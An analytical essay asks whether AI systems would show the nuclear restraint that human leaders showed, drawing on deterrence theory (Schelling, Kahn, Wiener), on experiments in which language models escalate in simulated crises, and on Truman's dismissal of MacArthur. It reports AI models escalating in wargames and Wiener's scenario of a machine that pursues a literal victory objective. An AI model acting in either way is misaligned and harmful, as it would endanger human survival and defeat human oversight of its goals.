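# Nuclear restraint and machine calculation: what the historical crises and the experiments show

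## The argument that machines would not hold back

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. During the Cold War, fighting between the United States and the Soviet Union was a real possibility in several crises. In some of them, a president or an officer rejected a more forceful course that advisers, war plans or standing procedure supported. Now that armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for intelligence analysis and planning, writers on nuclear policy have returned to these crises to ask whether a computer with the same information and doctrine would have made the same choice.

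The clearest recent statement of the pessimistic answer is *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. It defends the agreement Xi Jinping and Joe Biden reached in late 2024 that AI should never have the power to start a nuclear war. It argues that an AI system trained on Cold War ideas, doctrines and procedures, and trusted with the decision, might have launched nuclear weapons where human beings held back. In its account, those people had better sense than the conventional wisdom of their day, and a compassion that a machine trained in cold rationality might have lacked. The commentary allows that very good AI might also have chosen restraint, perhaps more reliably than some people, and that nobody should count on humans to hold back every time.

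Parke (2023), who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, made a similar argument, writing that people averted past disasters by trusting their own judgement over information from machines. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, went further in the journal *Survival* in 2026. According to a Russian news summary, RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, he argues that doubt, fear and caution keep deterrence stable, even though they look like defects in a decision-maker.

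Deterrence means preventing an act through the prospect of retaliation. Between two nuclear powers, it depends on each side believing that the other could still retaliate after a first strike. A first strike is a nuclear attack made before the other side has used nuclear weapons. Escalation is a move to a more violent or dangerous level of conflict. It can happen before anyone fires, for example when a country loads real warheads onto aircraft.

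Hesitation can weaken deterrence. A deterrent threat would be ruinous to carry out, so an enemy may doubt it, especially if the leader making it is known for second thoughts. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. According to RTVI's summary, Orlando also accepts that an attacker is less likely to strike if it suspects the reply will be automatic, free of conscience or hesitation. A government might therefore want a machine that does not hold back, even though hesitation could prevent a launch in a false alarm.

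The full argument has four premises:

1. In real crises, leaders declined force that doctrine or their advisers favoured.
2. What held them back was not calculation.
3. A machine would lack it.
4. The machine would have real influence on the decision.

The conclusion that machines would make nuclear war more likely depends on several claims, all of which must hold and which need different kinds of evidence. Minutes, memoranda and cables can show whether leaders declined to use force. Their motives are harder to establish, though records of deliberation help, as do surveys and wargames (simulated conflicts in which players act as decision-makers). Theory, the history of the automated systems that states have built, and experiments with language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer in text) bear on what a machine would lack. Laws, command arrangements and procurement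 bear on how much influence it would have. The Brookings commentary assumes that influence, since its imagined Cold War machine already has the job of deciding.

### What counts as restraint

From here on, restraint means declining a more forceful option that was available and had serious backing, and accepting some disadvantage to one's own side by doing so. By this definition, leaders do not show restraint if they have no forces in range, if nobody senior supports the forceful option, or if the peaceful course benefits their side more.

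The word "restraint" covers three different acts. The first is not using nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War, when a small nuclear weapon would have been useful against Iraqi troops in the desert, would not have killed many civilians, and Iraq could not have responded with nuclear weapons. The second is not starting a conventional fight that could become nuclear, which was the main issue for Truman over China in 1951, Eisenhower over Hungary in 1956 and Kennedy over Berlin in 1961. The third is not acting on a warning, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov treated a missile alarm as false in 1983.

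A machine might be good at one kind of restraint and bad at another. Refusing to use nuclear weapons depends on what one is willing to do, but refusing to act on a warning depends largely on what one believes, and a machine with a sound estimate of how often alarms are false could do that well. Staying out of a conventional fight depends on a forecast of where the fight would lead, and competent advisers disagree about such forecasts. Of the three episodes in the Brookings commentary, one concerns a conventional air strike and two concern alarming signals from the other side. In none of them did a leader turn down a nuclear strike that advisers had urged, so findings about why states avoid using nuclear weapons do not apply to these episodes without further argument.

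### Why leaders might have held back

Most scholarship on motive concerns nuclear use. Tannenwald concedes at the start that it is very hard to determine why something did not happen. The long period without nuclear use was also a period without conventional war between the major powers, so a general reluctance to fight could explain the restraint that people credit to nuclear fear.

Fear of retaliation, the usual explanation for nuclear restraint, fits confrontations between two nuclear powers but fits other cases poorly. The United States held back when it had a nuclear monopoly or an overwhelming advantage, and again in Vietnam. Britain did not use nuclear weapons in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. The opponents in these three wars could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

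Leaders may also have seen little military use for nuclear weapons. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button*, reviewed declassified records of Cold War wargames and found that senior American officials held back partly because they thought conventional weapons would work better. The survey experiment *Atomic Aversion* similarly found that the American public had a weak aversion to nuclear use and that its attitudes depended largely on military utility.

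Concern for reputation may also explain restraint. In *Taboo or tradition*, the political scientist T. V. Paul (2010) argues that states deter themselves because the horrendous effects of a nuclear attack would make the user lose standing with others. In his view, this has produced a tradition of non-use, which governments could abandon if circumstances pressed them. A reviewer of Paul's *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* described non-use, on this account, as "a social norm based on calculation of interest". If that is right, it counts against the second premise, because the norm itself comes from calculation.

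The main rival to these accounts is the nuclear taboo, a moral aversion to using nuclear weapons that makes their use seem wrong or unthinkable, whatever the military gain. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the taboo as the belief about non-use rather than non-use itself, which keeps the explanation from being circular. She finds at its core an older moral intuition that it is wrong to kill the innocent and to cause excessive destruction. Her best evidence against a purely self-interested account is that non-nuclear states and a popular movement pressed for the taboo, while the US government resisted it for years to keep the right to rely on nuclear weapons.

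Paul objects that a real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states plan for nuclear use and have considered it in many crises. Tannenwald grants that the prohibition lacks some features of other taboos, but replies that it works as one because people believe it is one. She claims only that no explanation of the record is complete without it, not that it explains most of the record. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* favors tradition over taboo, partly because that is the more modest claim. That seems fair for the public record as a whole, though it leaves open what motivated a particular president on a given day.

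Another explanation for human restraint is emotion and empathy. The Brookings commentary credits people with compassion, and Orlando lists doubt, fear and caution. Scholars have studied this explanation less than the others. One suggestive source is *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of the political and military games that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran in the 1950s. It treats the games' physical, face-to-face play as essential to their ethics, in contrast to the computer-based games that followed.

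Carol Atkinson, reviewing Tannenwald's book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, lists two more explanations that Tannenwald considers: material constraints, such as a lack of suitable forces, and the growing obsolescence of all major war. Both could help explain why no nuclear war has happened, but they do little to explain why a leader who was already in a crisis and had the means to use nuclear weapons declined to do so.

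How far any of this supports the second premise depends on what counts as calculation. Calculation contrasts most naturally with judgement, which means deciding a particular case by weighing considerations that no prior rule has ranked. A president who fears retaliation, worries about allies and dislikes killing civilians may be thinking entirely about consequences, but he is still exercising judgement if doctrine does not specify how to trade one against another. A designer could program a machine to count retaliation, military futility and lost reputation against using nuclear weapons, once somebody had settled their weights. The designer could also encode moral aversion as a flat prohibition, which software might follow more reliably than people do. It is less obvious how to encode compassion. The premise is therefore strongest if leaders held back out of feeling, or because they weighed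 considerations without a fixed ranking, and weak if they simply feared retaliation.

### What a machine would lack

Machine calculation means choosing or recommending an action by a formal procedure run on a computer. A system of fixed rules matches a situation to a response that its designers wrote beforehand. A scoring model gives numbers to signs of danger, or to options, and adds them up. Game-theoretic optimisation searches for the best strategy against an opponent who is also choosing well, as measured by an objective, the quantity its designers set it to maximise or minimise. A trained language model produces an answer from patterns learned in training, without such an objective for the particular crisis.

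Military users more often sort AI by the job it does. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), for example, separates classification models, predictive models and generative AI. A classifier might label a radar return as a missile, a predictive model might estimate whether an adversary is preparing to attack, and a generative model might draft the list of options. Only the generative model chooses or recommends anything, but the other two affect what a person or another program then chooses.

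What a machine would lack depends on its procedure. A rule-based system would lack any exception that nobody thought to write, and a scoring or game-theoretic system would leave out or undervalue any consequence that its designers did. Designers could in principle correct these faults in the specification, so the second premise can be true while the third is false. Leaders may have held back out of revulsion, and a machine that assigned a large enough penalty to nuclear use would have held back as well. The reverse is also possible, since leaders may have held back after sober calculation where a machine with a cruder objective would have attacked.

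In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest that language models escalate readily in simulated crises, including those run by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, because of their training data. The published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats, commitment and resolve extensively, but has much less on how to back down or tolerate defeat. Official statements are even more skewed, because states publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons so that adversaries will be deterred. The private discussions in which officials probe the limits of that willingness seldom reach the training data. Panda and Reddie present this explanation as plausible but not proven.

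If they are right, the Brookings thesis is somewhat stronger, since a machine trained on the doctrine of the day would have learned from texts written partly to frighten Moscow. But the thesis is about a machine trained on doctrine. A model trained on the wider written record would also have learned from the memoirs, protest literature and moral arguments through which Tannenwald traces the taboo.

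### Deciding and advising

A machine could influence a nuclear decision through delegation or decision support. Under delegation, a government authorizes a machine or a subordinate to act without further approval. Under decision support, a human makes the decision, informed by the machine's output.

States look unlikely to delegate a launch decision to machines at present. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) lists several obstacles. American defence legislation for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, no data exist on how to fight a nuclear war, and an enemy could tamper with a system's inputs. The essay gives most weight to politics, on the grounds that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, are confident in themselves and will not give away the gravest decision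 of their lives. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), judged that nuclear operations were a low priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI.

The AI Frontiers essay extends the same reasoning to advice, arguing that no leader would blindly follow a machine against his or her own judgement. This part is less convincing. A president may well overrule a recommendation that is known to come from a machine, but most of what a president learns in a crisis comes through other people, who may have used software to produce the estimate, the summary or the list of options.

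In *The Machine Beneath* (2018), three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley, imagined how a war could start this way. In their story, China and the United States both use advisory systems but keep every lethal decision in human hands. After a collision at sea sinks a Chinese ship, China's system automatically begins non-lethal preparations in logistics, cyber operations and space. The American system flags these as signs of an attack and recommends a show of force. The Chinese system classifies the show of force as the prelude to a strike and recommends striking first. Within two hours of the collision, leaders on both sides have authorised a limited nuclear exchange. The story is fiction and can't show how likely such a war is, but it describes a mechanism that would still operate under a ban on delegating lethal decisions to machines. Each leader believes that an attack is coming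 or has already begun, so compassion or a taboo on nuclear use can do little to restrain them.

Some reporting suggests that AI is already entering these earlier stages. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes its growing use in "left of launch" systems, which help predict an enemy launch and identify what an attacker could disable beforehand. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* gives an account, which it attributes to the US Department of War, of an AI-assisted intelligence report that falsely flagged a Chinese vessel as carrying nuclear-weapons components and nearly led American forces to board it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect the danger to come from AI that amplifies human blind spots, speeds up escalation and overwhelms decision-makers with information.

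Although the AI Frontiers essay expresses confidence about launch authority, it agrees that AI makes human error more likely, partly because AI-enabled hypersonic weapons could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. The fourth premise is therefore much easier to defend when a machine advises people than when it makes the decision. But the Brookings thesis, and many of the experiments people cite to support it, concern a machine that decides.

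## What theory predicts a calculating system would do

Suppose a government handed the decision to a machine that picks the option with the lowest expected loss, meaning the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. In a crisis, the machine has two options. Accepting a setback means a loss of 10 units. Using force avoids the setback but carries a probability p of general war, which would mean a loss of C. The expected loss from using force is p times C, so the machine attacks whenever that product is below 10.

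With p at 5 per cent, the break-even value of C is 200. If the designers cap the cost of war at 100, perhaps because they count only their own military losses, force has an expected cost of 5 and the machine attacks. If they count deaths on all sides and arrive at 10,000, the expected cost is 500 and the machine accepts the setback. Both machines have the same information and do the same arithmetic, so calculation does not by itself lead to either war or restraint.

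The decision also depends heavily on how the machine accounts for uncertainty about p. If C is still 10,000 and the best estimate of p is only 0.05 per cent, the expected loss from using force is 5, and the machine attacks. If the designers allow a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is 5 per cent, the average probability rises to about 0.55 per cent and the expected loss to about 55, so the machine holds back. A very low estimate of p can be too low by much more than it can be too high, so allowing for error usually favours caution when C is large.

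The example leaves out the probability, q, that accepting the setback also leads to war. Including it raises the expected loss from the setback to 10 + qC, so force has the lower expected loss whenever (p − q)C is below 10. If q is greater than p, the machine attacks however high C is, and raising C strengthens the case for attacking. With p at 5 per cent, q at 6 per cent and C at 10,000, the expected loss is 500 from force and 610 from the setback. Counting every death on both sides is no safeguard if the machine's estimates imply that war is coming anyway. The RAND strategist Herman Kahn (1960), in *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards*, thought that even a moderately irresponsible leader would not start a nuclear war for gain, but that a leader might start one because every alternative looked worse.

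Human governments do not have a fixed C. In "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) observes that the people who share in a decision differ in their values and in how they read the enemy. A hurried decision may depend on who is in the room and who argues most forcefully. He concludes that no government has a firm plan for every important contingency. A machine with a fixed objective would remove that variation, but any error in the objective would recur in every crisis.

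### The case for preventive war

John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory, is the usual example of someone whose calculations led him to favor war. Field (2014) writes in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur* that von Neumann saw the American-Soviet confrontation as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. Here, defecting means striking first. A first strike may destroy the forces of an opponent who is holding back, and it limits the damage from one who is about to attack. The first round would probably be the last, so the players could not build trust over time. A rational player who cared only about his own side would therefore attack at once.

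Von Neumann is usually quoted as wanting to bomb today rather than tomorrow, and at one o'clock rather than five, but this is a reported remark that later authors have taken from one another's books. The 1944 treatise on games that he wrote with Oskar Morgenstern did not discuss the Prisoner's Dilemma, because nobody had formalised it yet. It is more certain that he favoured preventive war than that he derived this view from a table of payoffs.

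Field replies that history falsified the prediction. Advocates of a first strike lost the argument in Washington in the late 1940s, through the 1950s and again in the crises of 1961 and 1962. He infers that deterrence works only because people are not the rational egoists the theory assumes. If he is right, this supports the pessimists, because a machine built as a rational egoist would have struck.

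But the inference depends on the payoffs. Striking first against a peaceful opponent is the better choice only if a successful attack leaves the attacker better off than continued peace. The attacker must also count the retaliation from whatever survives, and even an entirely selfish player will prefer peace if it expects to lose several cities. Field is therefore wrong to treat some possibility of disarming the enemy as enough to create the dilemma.

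Kahn worked through a case in which the attacker might expect to lose very little. He imagined that the Soviet Union had secretly acquired 300 missiles and aimed six at each of about fifty home bases for American bombers. If each missile had one chance in two of working, each base would have one chance in 64 of surviving. Kahn put the chance of destroying all fifty at better than even, although his own figures give about 45 per cent. That chance is also sensitive to the missiles' reliability, and would fall to about 9 per cent if they worked 40 per cent of the time instead of 50.

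Kahn warned that nobody could predict the outcome of such an attack, because basic data, intelligence leaks and firing discipline were all uncertain. He also thought that many professionals treated it as a simple engineering problem, and that it would be irresponsible to rely on Soviet planners knowing better. A machine's calculations would reflect whichever view its designers held. American officials made similar calculations in 1961, when the White House aide Carl Kaysen worked on a plan for a limited first strike.

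### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A government that wants peace can still calculate that it should attack if it fears that the other side is about to. Suppose it assigns a loss of 0 to peace, 100 to suffering a first strike, and 60 to striking first, because the victim would retaliate with whatever it had left. Striking first brings a loss of 60 whatever the other side intended, while waiting brings an expected loss of 100 multiplied by the probability that the other side attacks. Striking is therefore the better choice once the government believes that probability exceeds 60 per cent. The threshold is above half because attacking a peaceful opponent adds a loss of 60, while waiting for a hostile one adds only 40.

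Each side knows that the other is making the same calculation. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could therefore drive each other to attack. The version in his book begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to shoot, and each knows that the other has this fear. It seems that even a small suspicion should grow, because each person's fear gives the other more reason to shoot.

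Schelling found that fear of a surprise attack does not build up gradually between calculating players. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0, and falling victim to a surprise −0.5. He then assumed that each player had some probability, known to both, of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or accident. If that probability is 20 per cent for each, waiting is worth 0.64 to both players and attacking is worth 0.40, so both wait. If it rises to 80 per cent for one of them, the other does better to attack (0.10 against −0.14), and the first player foresees this and attacks as well. Unless the basic danger is large enough to make one player attack, the players' fear of each other's fear adds nothing to it.

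The spiral does appear when people shoot because they are nervous. Each man's fear makes him more likely to fire, which frightens the other and makes him more likely to fire too. This fits poorly with Orlando's view that fear and doubt keep deterrence stable, since the calculating players in Schelling's model are steadier than the nervous ones. Orlando may, however, mean fear of starting a war rather than fear of suffering one.

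Machines can bring the spiral back through their warning systems. A warning system can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. As the danger of attack grows, a rational operator will demand less evidence before responding, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. That puts the opponent in greater danger, so it demands less evidence too. Schelling called this the "rational, mechanical counterpart" of nervousness. Depending on the parameters, the two systems either stabilise or push each other towards war.

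Kahn agreed that pre-emption of this kind could follow from correct calculation, but he ranked it low among the likely causes of war. He believed leaders in conscious control would much rather draw back and accept the risk than make war inevitable. This belief is close to the second premise of the pessimists' argument. If Kahn was right about people, a machine that struck at 61 per cent would be more dangerous than a president who made the same calculation and waited.

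The best remedy is to change the payoffs. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, called for forces that could survive an attack and so would not have to launch at the first alarm. If such forces on both sides raised the loss from striking first from 60 to 95, the threshold would rise to 95 per cent. Schelling also argued that a country could gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or by paying to improve its enemy's alert system. He compared this to buying a padlock for a distrustful business partner so that the two can share a vault.

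Calculating the probability of an attack correctly also encourages restraint. Suppose that an attack is under way on one occasion in a thousand, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of quiet occasions. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack is only about 9 per cent, far below the threshold. In a severe crisis, however, a machine might start from a much higher figure, and there is no record of past nuclear attacks against which to check it.

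### A machine that takes victory literally

The mathematician Norbert Wiener worried more about the objective than about the probabilities. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day control the button in a nuclear war. Designers would have to train them on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed national survival.

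In his later book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener likened such a machine to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation when their son dies in an accident at work. A machine set to play for victory will likewise ignore everything else, and will accept the extermination of its own side unless its programmers include survival in the definition of victory.

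Programmers can tell a machine to consider survival, and then civilian deaths, allies and the enemy's population, but Wiener argued that people seldom state a wish completely. They act, look at the result and correct themselves. Anyone who builds a machine that runs to the end without inspection has to foresee every step instead. Fail-safe devices help only against dangers that somebody has already recognised.

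A more promising reply is to leave the machine's objective partly open, so that it treats its score as imperfect evidence of what its owners want and asks them before doing anything irreversible. This works if there is time to ask. It also returns the decision to people, so it is a reason to use the machine as an adviser.

### Considerations without a common scale

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist and game theorist, attacked the strategists from within their own discipline in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). According to Burns (1965), in *Must Strategy and Conscience Be Disjoined?*, the book's first two parts criticise theories of rational decision and the hazards of strategic thinking, and the third offers a way of thinking in which conscience is central. According to a 1970 review of several of his books in The New York Review of Books, Rapoport's main charges were that strategists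 had treated the Cold War as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. They had also presented their theory as neutral, although it made moral assumptions, since its players disregard what happens to their opponents. Rapoport considered any rationality that ignored human feeling about mass killing fatally flawed.

The zero-sum charge does not apply to Schelling's model, in which both players rank peace above every other outcome. A calculating machine can also take its opponent's losses into account. In the opening example, the machine that counted war as a loss of 10,000 included the enemy's dead. Rapoport's own experiments also bear on von Neumann's case, because they suggest that people can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Over 300 rounds played for money, more than half of the pairs of men settled into cooperation. This result offers some reassurance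 about crises, because they recur, but very little about a nuclear war.

The numbers themselves are still open to doubt. The same review warns that an exact figure can hide how rough the approximation behind it is. A value of 10,000 for general war looks like a measurement, but it is a moral view about how many foreigners' lives are worth one political setback.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing. He defined deciding as a computation that a programmer can in principle specify, whereas choosing requires judgement, which draws on a person's whole experience of life and can compare things that share no scale. He concluded that people ought not to give some tasks to computers, even if computers could do them.

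Amadae (2018) argues in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* that game theory caused a similar loss in Cold War strategy by reducing rationality to following rules, which a human or machine can do without understanding the problem. Amadae also argues that the theory favours preparing to fight and win a nuclear war over keeping weapons only for retaliation. This second claim is harder to accept, because von Neumann and Schelling drew such different policies from the same theory.

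Weizenbaum's distinction concerns what kind of act a decision is and does not predict the outcome. A machine with a flat prohibition on first use would hold back without understanding why, and people with excellent judgement have recommended war. The distinction matters in one practical respect, because a person who sees where an objective leads can decide that the objective was wrong, as a president might on reading what a recommended strike would do. A system that only optimises a fixed objective cannot do this. A language model might, since it can produce arguments against its own instructions, but only experiments can settle how often it would act on them.

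### Who sets the cost of war

Most of these replies assume that somebody puts sensible values into the machine, which Wiener doubted. With no such war to learn from, all estimates of the damage were conjecture, and he expected those who gave the lowest estimates to be regarded as patriots. He also noted that the armed forces and the missile companies would lose much of their purpose if nuclear war turned out to be senseless. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in the magazine *Dissent*, similarly charged that the academic strategists' analyses described policies they had already chosen to support and did nothing to validate them. A designer could likewise adjust C until the machine recommended the policy that doctrine already prescribed.

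Kahn tried to estimate how many deaths Western governments would accept if deterrence failed. He judged that the United States and NATO would reluctantly contemplate one or two hundred million, partly because they did not expect it to fail. He thought they would not buy a system whose malfunction could kill one or two billion, and would prefer a weaker deterrent if openly given the choice. Programming a machine would force that choice into the open, provided that people outside the programme could see the number of deaths it treated as acceptable.

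Deterrence gives governments a reason to have the machine assign a low number to the harm of war, or to let the enemy think it does. An opponent that rates the harm at 100 is more frightening than one that rates it at 10,000. But if the threat fails, a government should want its machine to use a higher number.

### Automatic threats

A machine that kept recalculating would struggle to make credible nuclear threats. Once the enemy's missiles have landed, retaliation saves nobody, so a system that minimised deaths from that moment on would not retaliate. Kahn described the same difficulty in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. It is rational for a driver to commit irrevocably to driving straight on, but not to keep that commitment if the other driver does not swerve, and if both commit, they crash. A government that wants to make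 a threat automatic therefore has to replace calculation with a fixed rule.

Kahn took this idea to its limit with an imaginary Doomsday Machine. For perhaps 10 billion dollars, a government would bury a device that could destroy the earth and connect it to a computer with sensors all over the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set it off. Kahn said a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. He thought the machine did better than any rival on the first five, in part because neither humane scruples nor enemy threats could stop it from going off.

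He rejected it because it failed on the sixth. A failure would automatically kill too many people, with no chance for anyone to intervene. Even with humans at the controls, he wrote, no government would pay to give a few individuals that power over the world. The reasoning is itself a calculation. A deterrent that fails once in a thousand times and kills three billion people has an expected toll of three million, while one that fails ten times as often and kills a hundred million has an expected toll of one million.

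A more ambitious version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, would enforce a published list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union. Kahn expected Moscow to rush out its own machine and list. Each list would begin by banning the other side's machine, and the first disagreement over the wording would end the world. In its introduction to an extract from Kahn's book, published as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), *Air Force Magazine* explains that he meant to dramatise the folly of treating nuclear war as instant, automatic and unstoppable. The officers and senior civilians he briefed disliked the device, but more than a few scientists and engineers were drawn to it, which disturbed him. In an excerpt published by WTTW, his former RAND colleague Daniel Ellsberg recalls that in 1961 Kahn was sure no such system existed. The Soviet Union later built a partly automatic system for retaliation,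 Perimeter.

An automatic threat is more credible than a human one only if the enemy knows about it, believes that it works and doubts that anyone would switch it off. Even then, it may add less deterrence than its advocates suppose. Schelling pointed out that governments in a crisis are never fully in control of events, so an opponent is already deterred by the fear that a confrontation will end in a war nobody chose. A government must also weigh any extra deterrence from automation against the risk of false alarms. If automatic retaliation cut the yearly chance of an enemy attack from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent but added a 1 per cent chance of launching by mistake, the total risk of war would rise from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent a year. Kahn considered even a 1 per cent yearly chance of accidental war too high to live with for long.

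## Truman and the dismissal of MacArthur, 1951

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, and the United States sent forces to defend the South under a United Nations (UN) command led by General Douglas MacArthur. Less than ten months later President Harry Truman dismissed MacArthur, who wanted to expand the war into China. Truman also sent atomic bombs across the Pacific that same week, so the dismissal was only partly a case of a president stopping a general from starting a nuclear war.

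Dingman (1988) found in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* that on the first evening Truman asked the Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, whether American aircraft could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg said it would take atomic bombs, and Truman ordered plans for such an attack in case the Soviet Union entered the war. Nobody present objected. Matray (2021) writes that Truman did not consider using atomic weapons until China intervened, which is hard to reconcile with that order.

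In July 1950, as the North Koreans drove south, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set aside a suggestion from their chairman, Omar Bradley, to make atomic weapons available to MacArthur. They doubted MacArthur's judgement, gave priority to defending Europe and did not expect the bombs to be decisive. Cumings adds in *Nuclear Threats Against North Korea* that they saw no targets large enough and worried about world opinion five years after Hiroshima. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain and then ten more to Guam, with atomic bombs complete except for their nuclear cores.

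### From the Chinese attack to the dismissal

MacArthur's landing at Inchon in September turned the war around, and his troops advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border. In late November a huge Chinese offensive drove them back. On 30 November Truman told reporters that he would take whatever steps the military situation required (Truman, 1950, *The President's News Conference*). Asked about the atomic bomb, he replied that its use had always been under active consideration. He added that he did not want to see it used, because it killed innocent men, women and children. He then said that the field commander would have charge of the weapons, which seemed to give MacArthur control of them. Later that day the White House explained that only the president could authorise their use and that he had not done so.

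The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. He received only a verbal promise of consultation, according to *How the Korean War Put Presidents in Charge of Nuclear Weapons* (Jang, 2018). The Joint Chiefs had recommended telling Attlee that the United States had no intention of using atomic weapons in Korea, unless it needed them to protect an evacuation or prevent a major military disaster.

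By March 1951 the front had steadied, and officials in Washington were drafting a presidential call for ceasefire talks. MacArthur undercut them by publicly warning China that the UN might extend the war beyond Korea. On 20 March he had written to Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, that there was "no substitute for victory" (*Message from General Douglas MacArthur to Congressman Joseph Martin*). Martin read the letter out in Congress on 5 April. Klein (2016), in *MacArthur vs. Truman*, quotes Truman's diary entry of 6 April, which called the letter "the last straw", and reports that Truman thought it rank insubordination.

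Truman announced the dismissal on 11 April, saying that MacArthur could not give wholehearted support to the policies of the American government and the UN. Teaching American History's *Address to Congress* notes that MacArthur had also defied an order to clear his public statements with the White House. In a broadcast that evening, Truman argued that widening the war would be tragically wrong. Officially, then, he dismissed MacArthur for insubordination over widening the war, and did not accuse him of wanting to use atomic bombs.

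### What MacArthur asked for

MacArthur's recorded requests varied with the fighting. On 13 July 1950 he told Vandenberg that he saw "a unique use for the atomic bomb" if China intervened. He wanted to use it to destroy the tunnels and bridges leading into Korea from Manchuria, the Chinese region across the border, and from Vladivostok in the Soviet Union. In early December, when the Chinese offensive was at its most alarming, he advised the visiting Army chief of staff to postpone any nuclear decision. Dingman takes this from the diary of an American air force general, and it is hard to reconcile with Jang's statement that MacArthur strongly urged nuclear warfare that month.

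The two accounts may describe different weeks. On 9 December, according to Cumings, MacArthur asked for a commander's discretion to use atomic weapons. On 24 December he submitted a list that called for 34 bombs, with 26 for targets whose destruction would slow the enemy's advance, four for invading forces and four for concentrations of aircraft. He was answering a formal request from the Pentagon, and historians disagree about whether the list was a recommendation. In late January he refused even to consider moving bombs forward to cover a retreat. On 10 March he asked for a "D-Day atomic capability" to keep control of the air, after reports that Chinese troops and Soviet bombers were massing in Manchuria.

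MacArthur's later statements contradict one another. Before the Senate in 1951, he asked for a tighter economic embargo, a naval blockade, reconnaissance flights over China and freedom for Chinese Nationalist troops to attack the mainland. He did not mention atomic bombs. In interviews from 1954, which newspapers published after his death, he claimed that he could have won in ten days by dropping about 30 atomic bombs across Manchuria and then laying a belt of radioactive cobalt from sea to sea. One of his generals recalled him considering a radioactive barrier in December 1950, but he never proposed it to the Joint Chiefs.

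In *Colossus*, the historian Niall Ferguson writes that MacArthur wanted to drop up to fifty atomic bombs on Chinese cities. Forces News' *Should Truman Have Stopped Worrying And Loved The Bomb?* checked the two books Ferguson cites and found that neither explicitly says so. The wartime requests concerned supply routes, troops and airfields. MacArthur's successor, Matthew Ridgway, renewed the December request in May 1951 and raised the number to 38 bombs, but Washington did not approve it.

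### The bombs sent to Guam

On the morning of 6 April, the day after Martin read out the letter, Bradley brought Truman reports of an enemy build-up. He also brought the Joint Chiefs' recommendation that MacArthur be authorized to retaliate against air bases in the Chinese regions of Manchuria and Shantung if a major air attack came from outside Korea. That afternoon Truman summoned Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that held the country's atomic bombs. He told Dean that enemy aircraft were parked wingtip to wingtip in Manchuria and that Soviet submarines had gathered at Vladivostok. Dean agreed to transfer nine complete bombs to the Air Force. Truman promised to consult a committee of the National Security Council before deciding to use them.

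The urgency faded within two days. The bombers had orders to wait on Guam instead of going on to Okinawa, and the officer who would lead a strike stayed in Nebraska. Bradley held back the directive on retaliation, which Truman had already approved, so MacArthur never received it.

Cumings argues that Truman removed MacArthur partly because he wanted a reliable commander on the scene in case he decided to use nuclear weapons. In *The Korean War*, Cumings adds that an order was not sent in the confusion of the dismissal. The website Countercurrents inserted the words "to nuke North Korea" when it quoted that passage in *Truman Put Nukes In Guam And Gave The Order To Nuke* (2017), which presents the passage as proof that Truman ordered a nuclear attack on North Korea and that only an accident prevented it.

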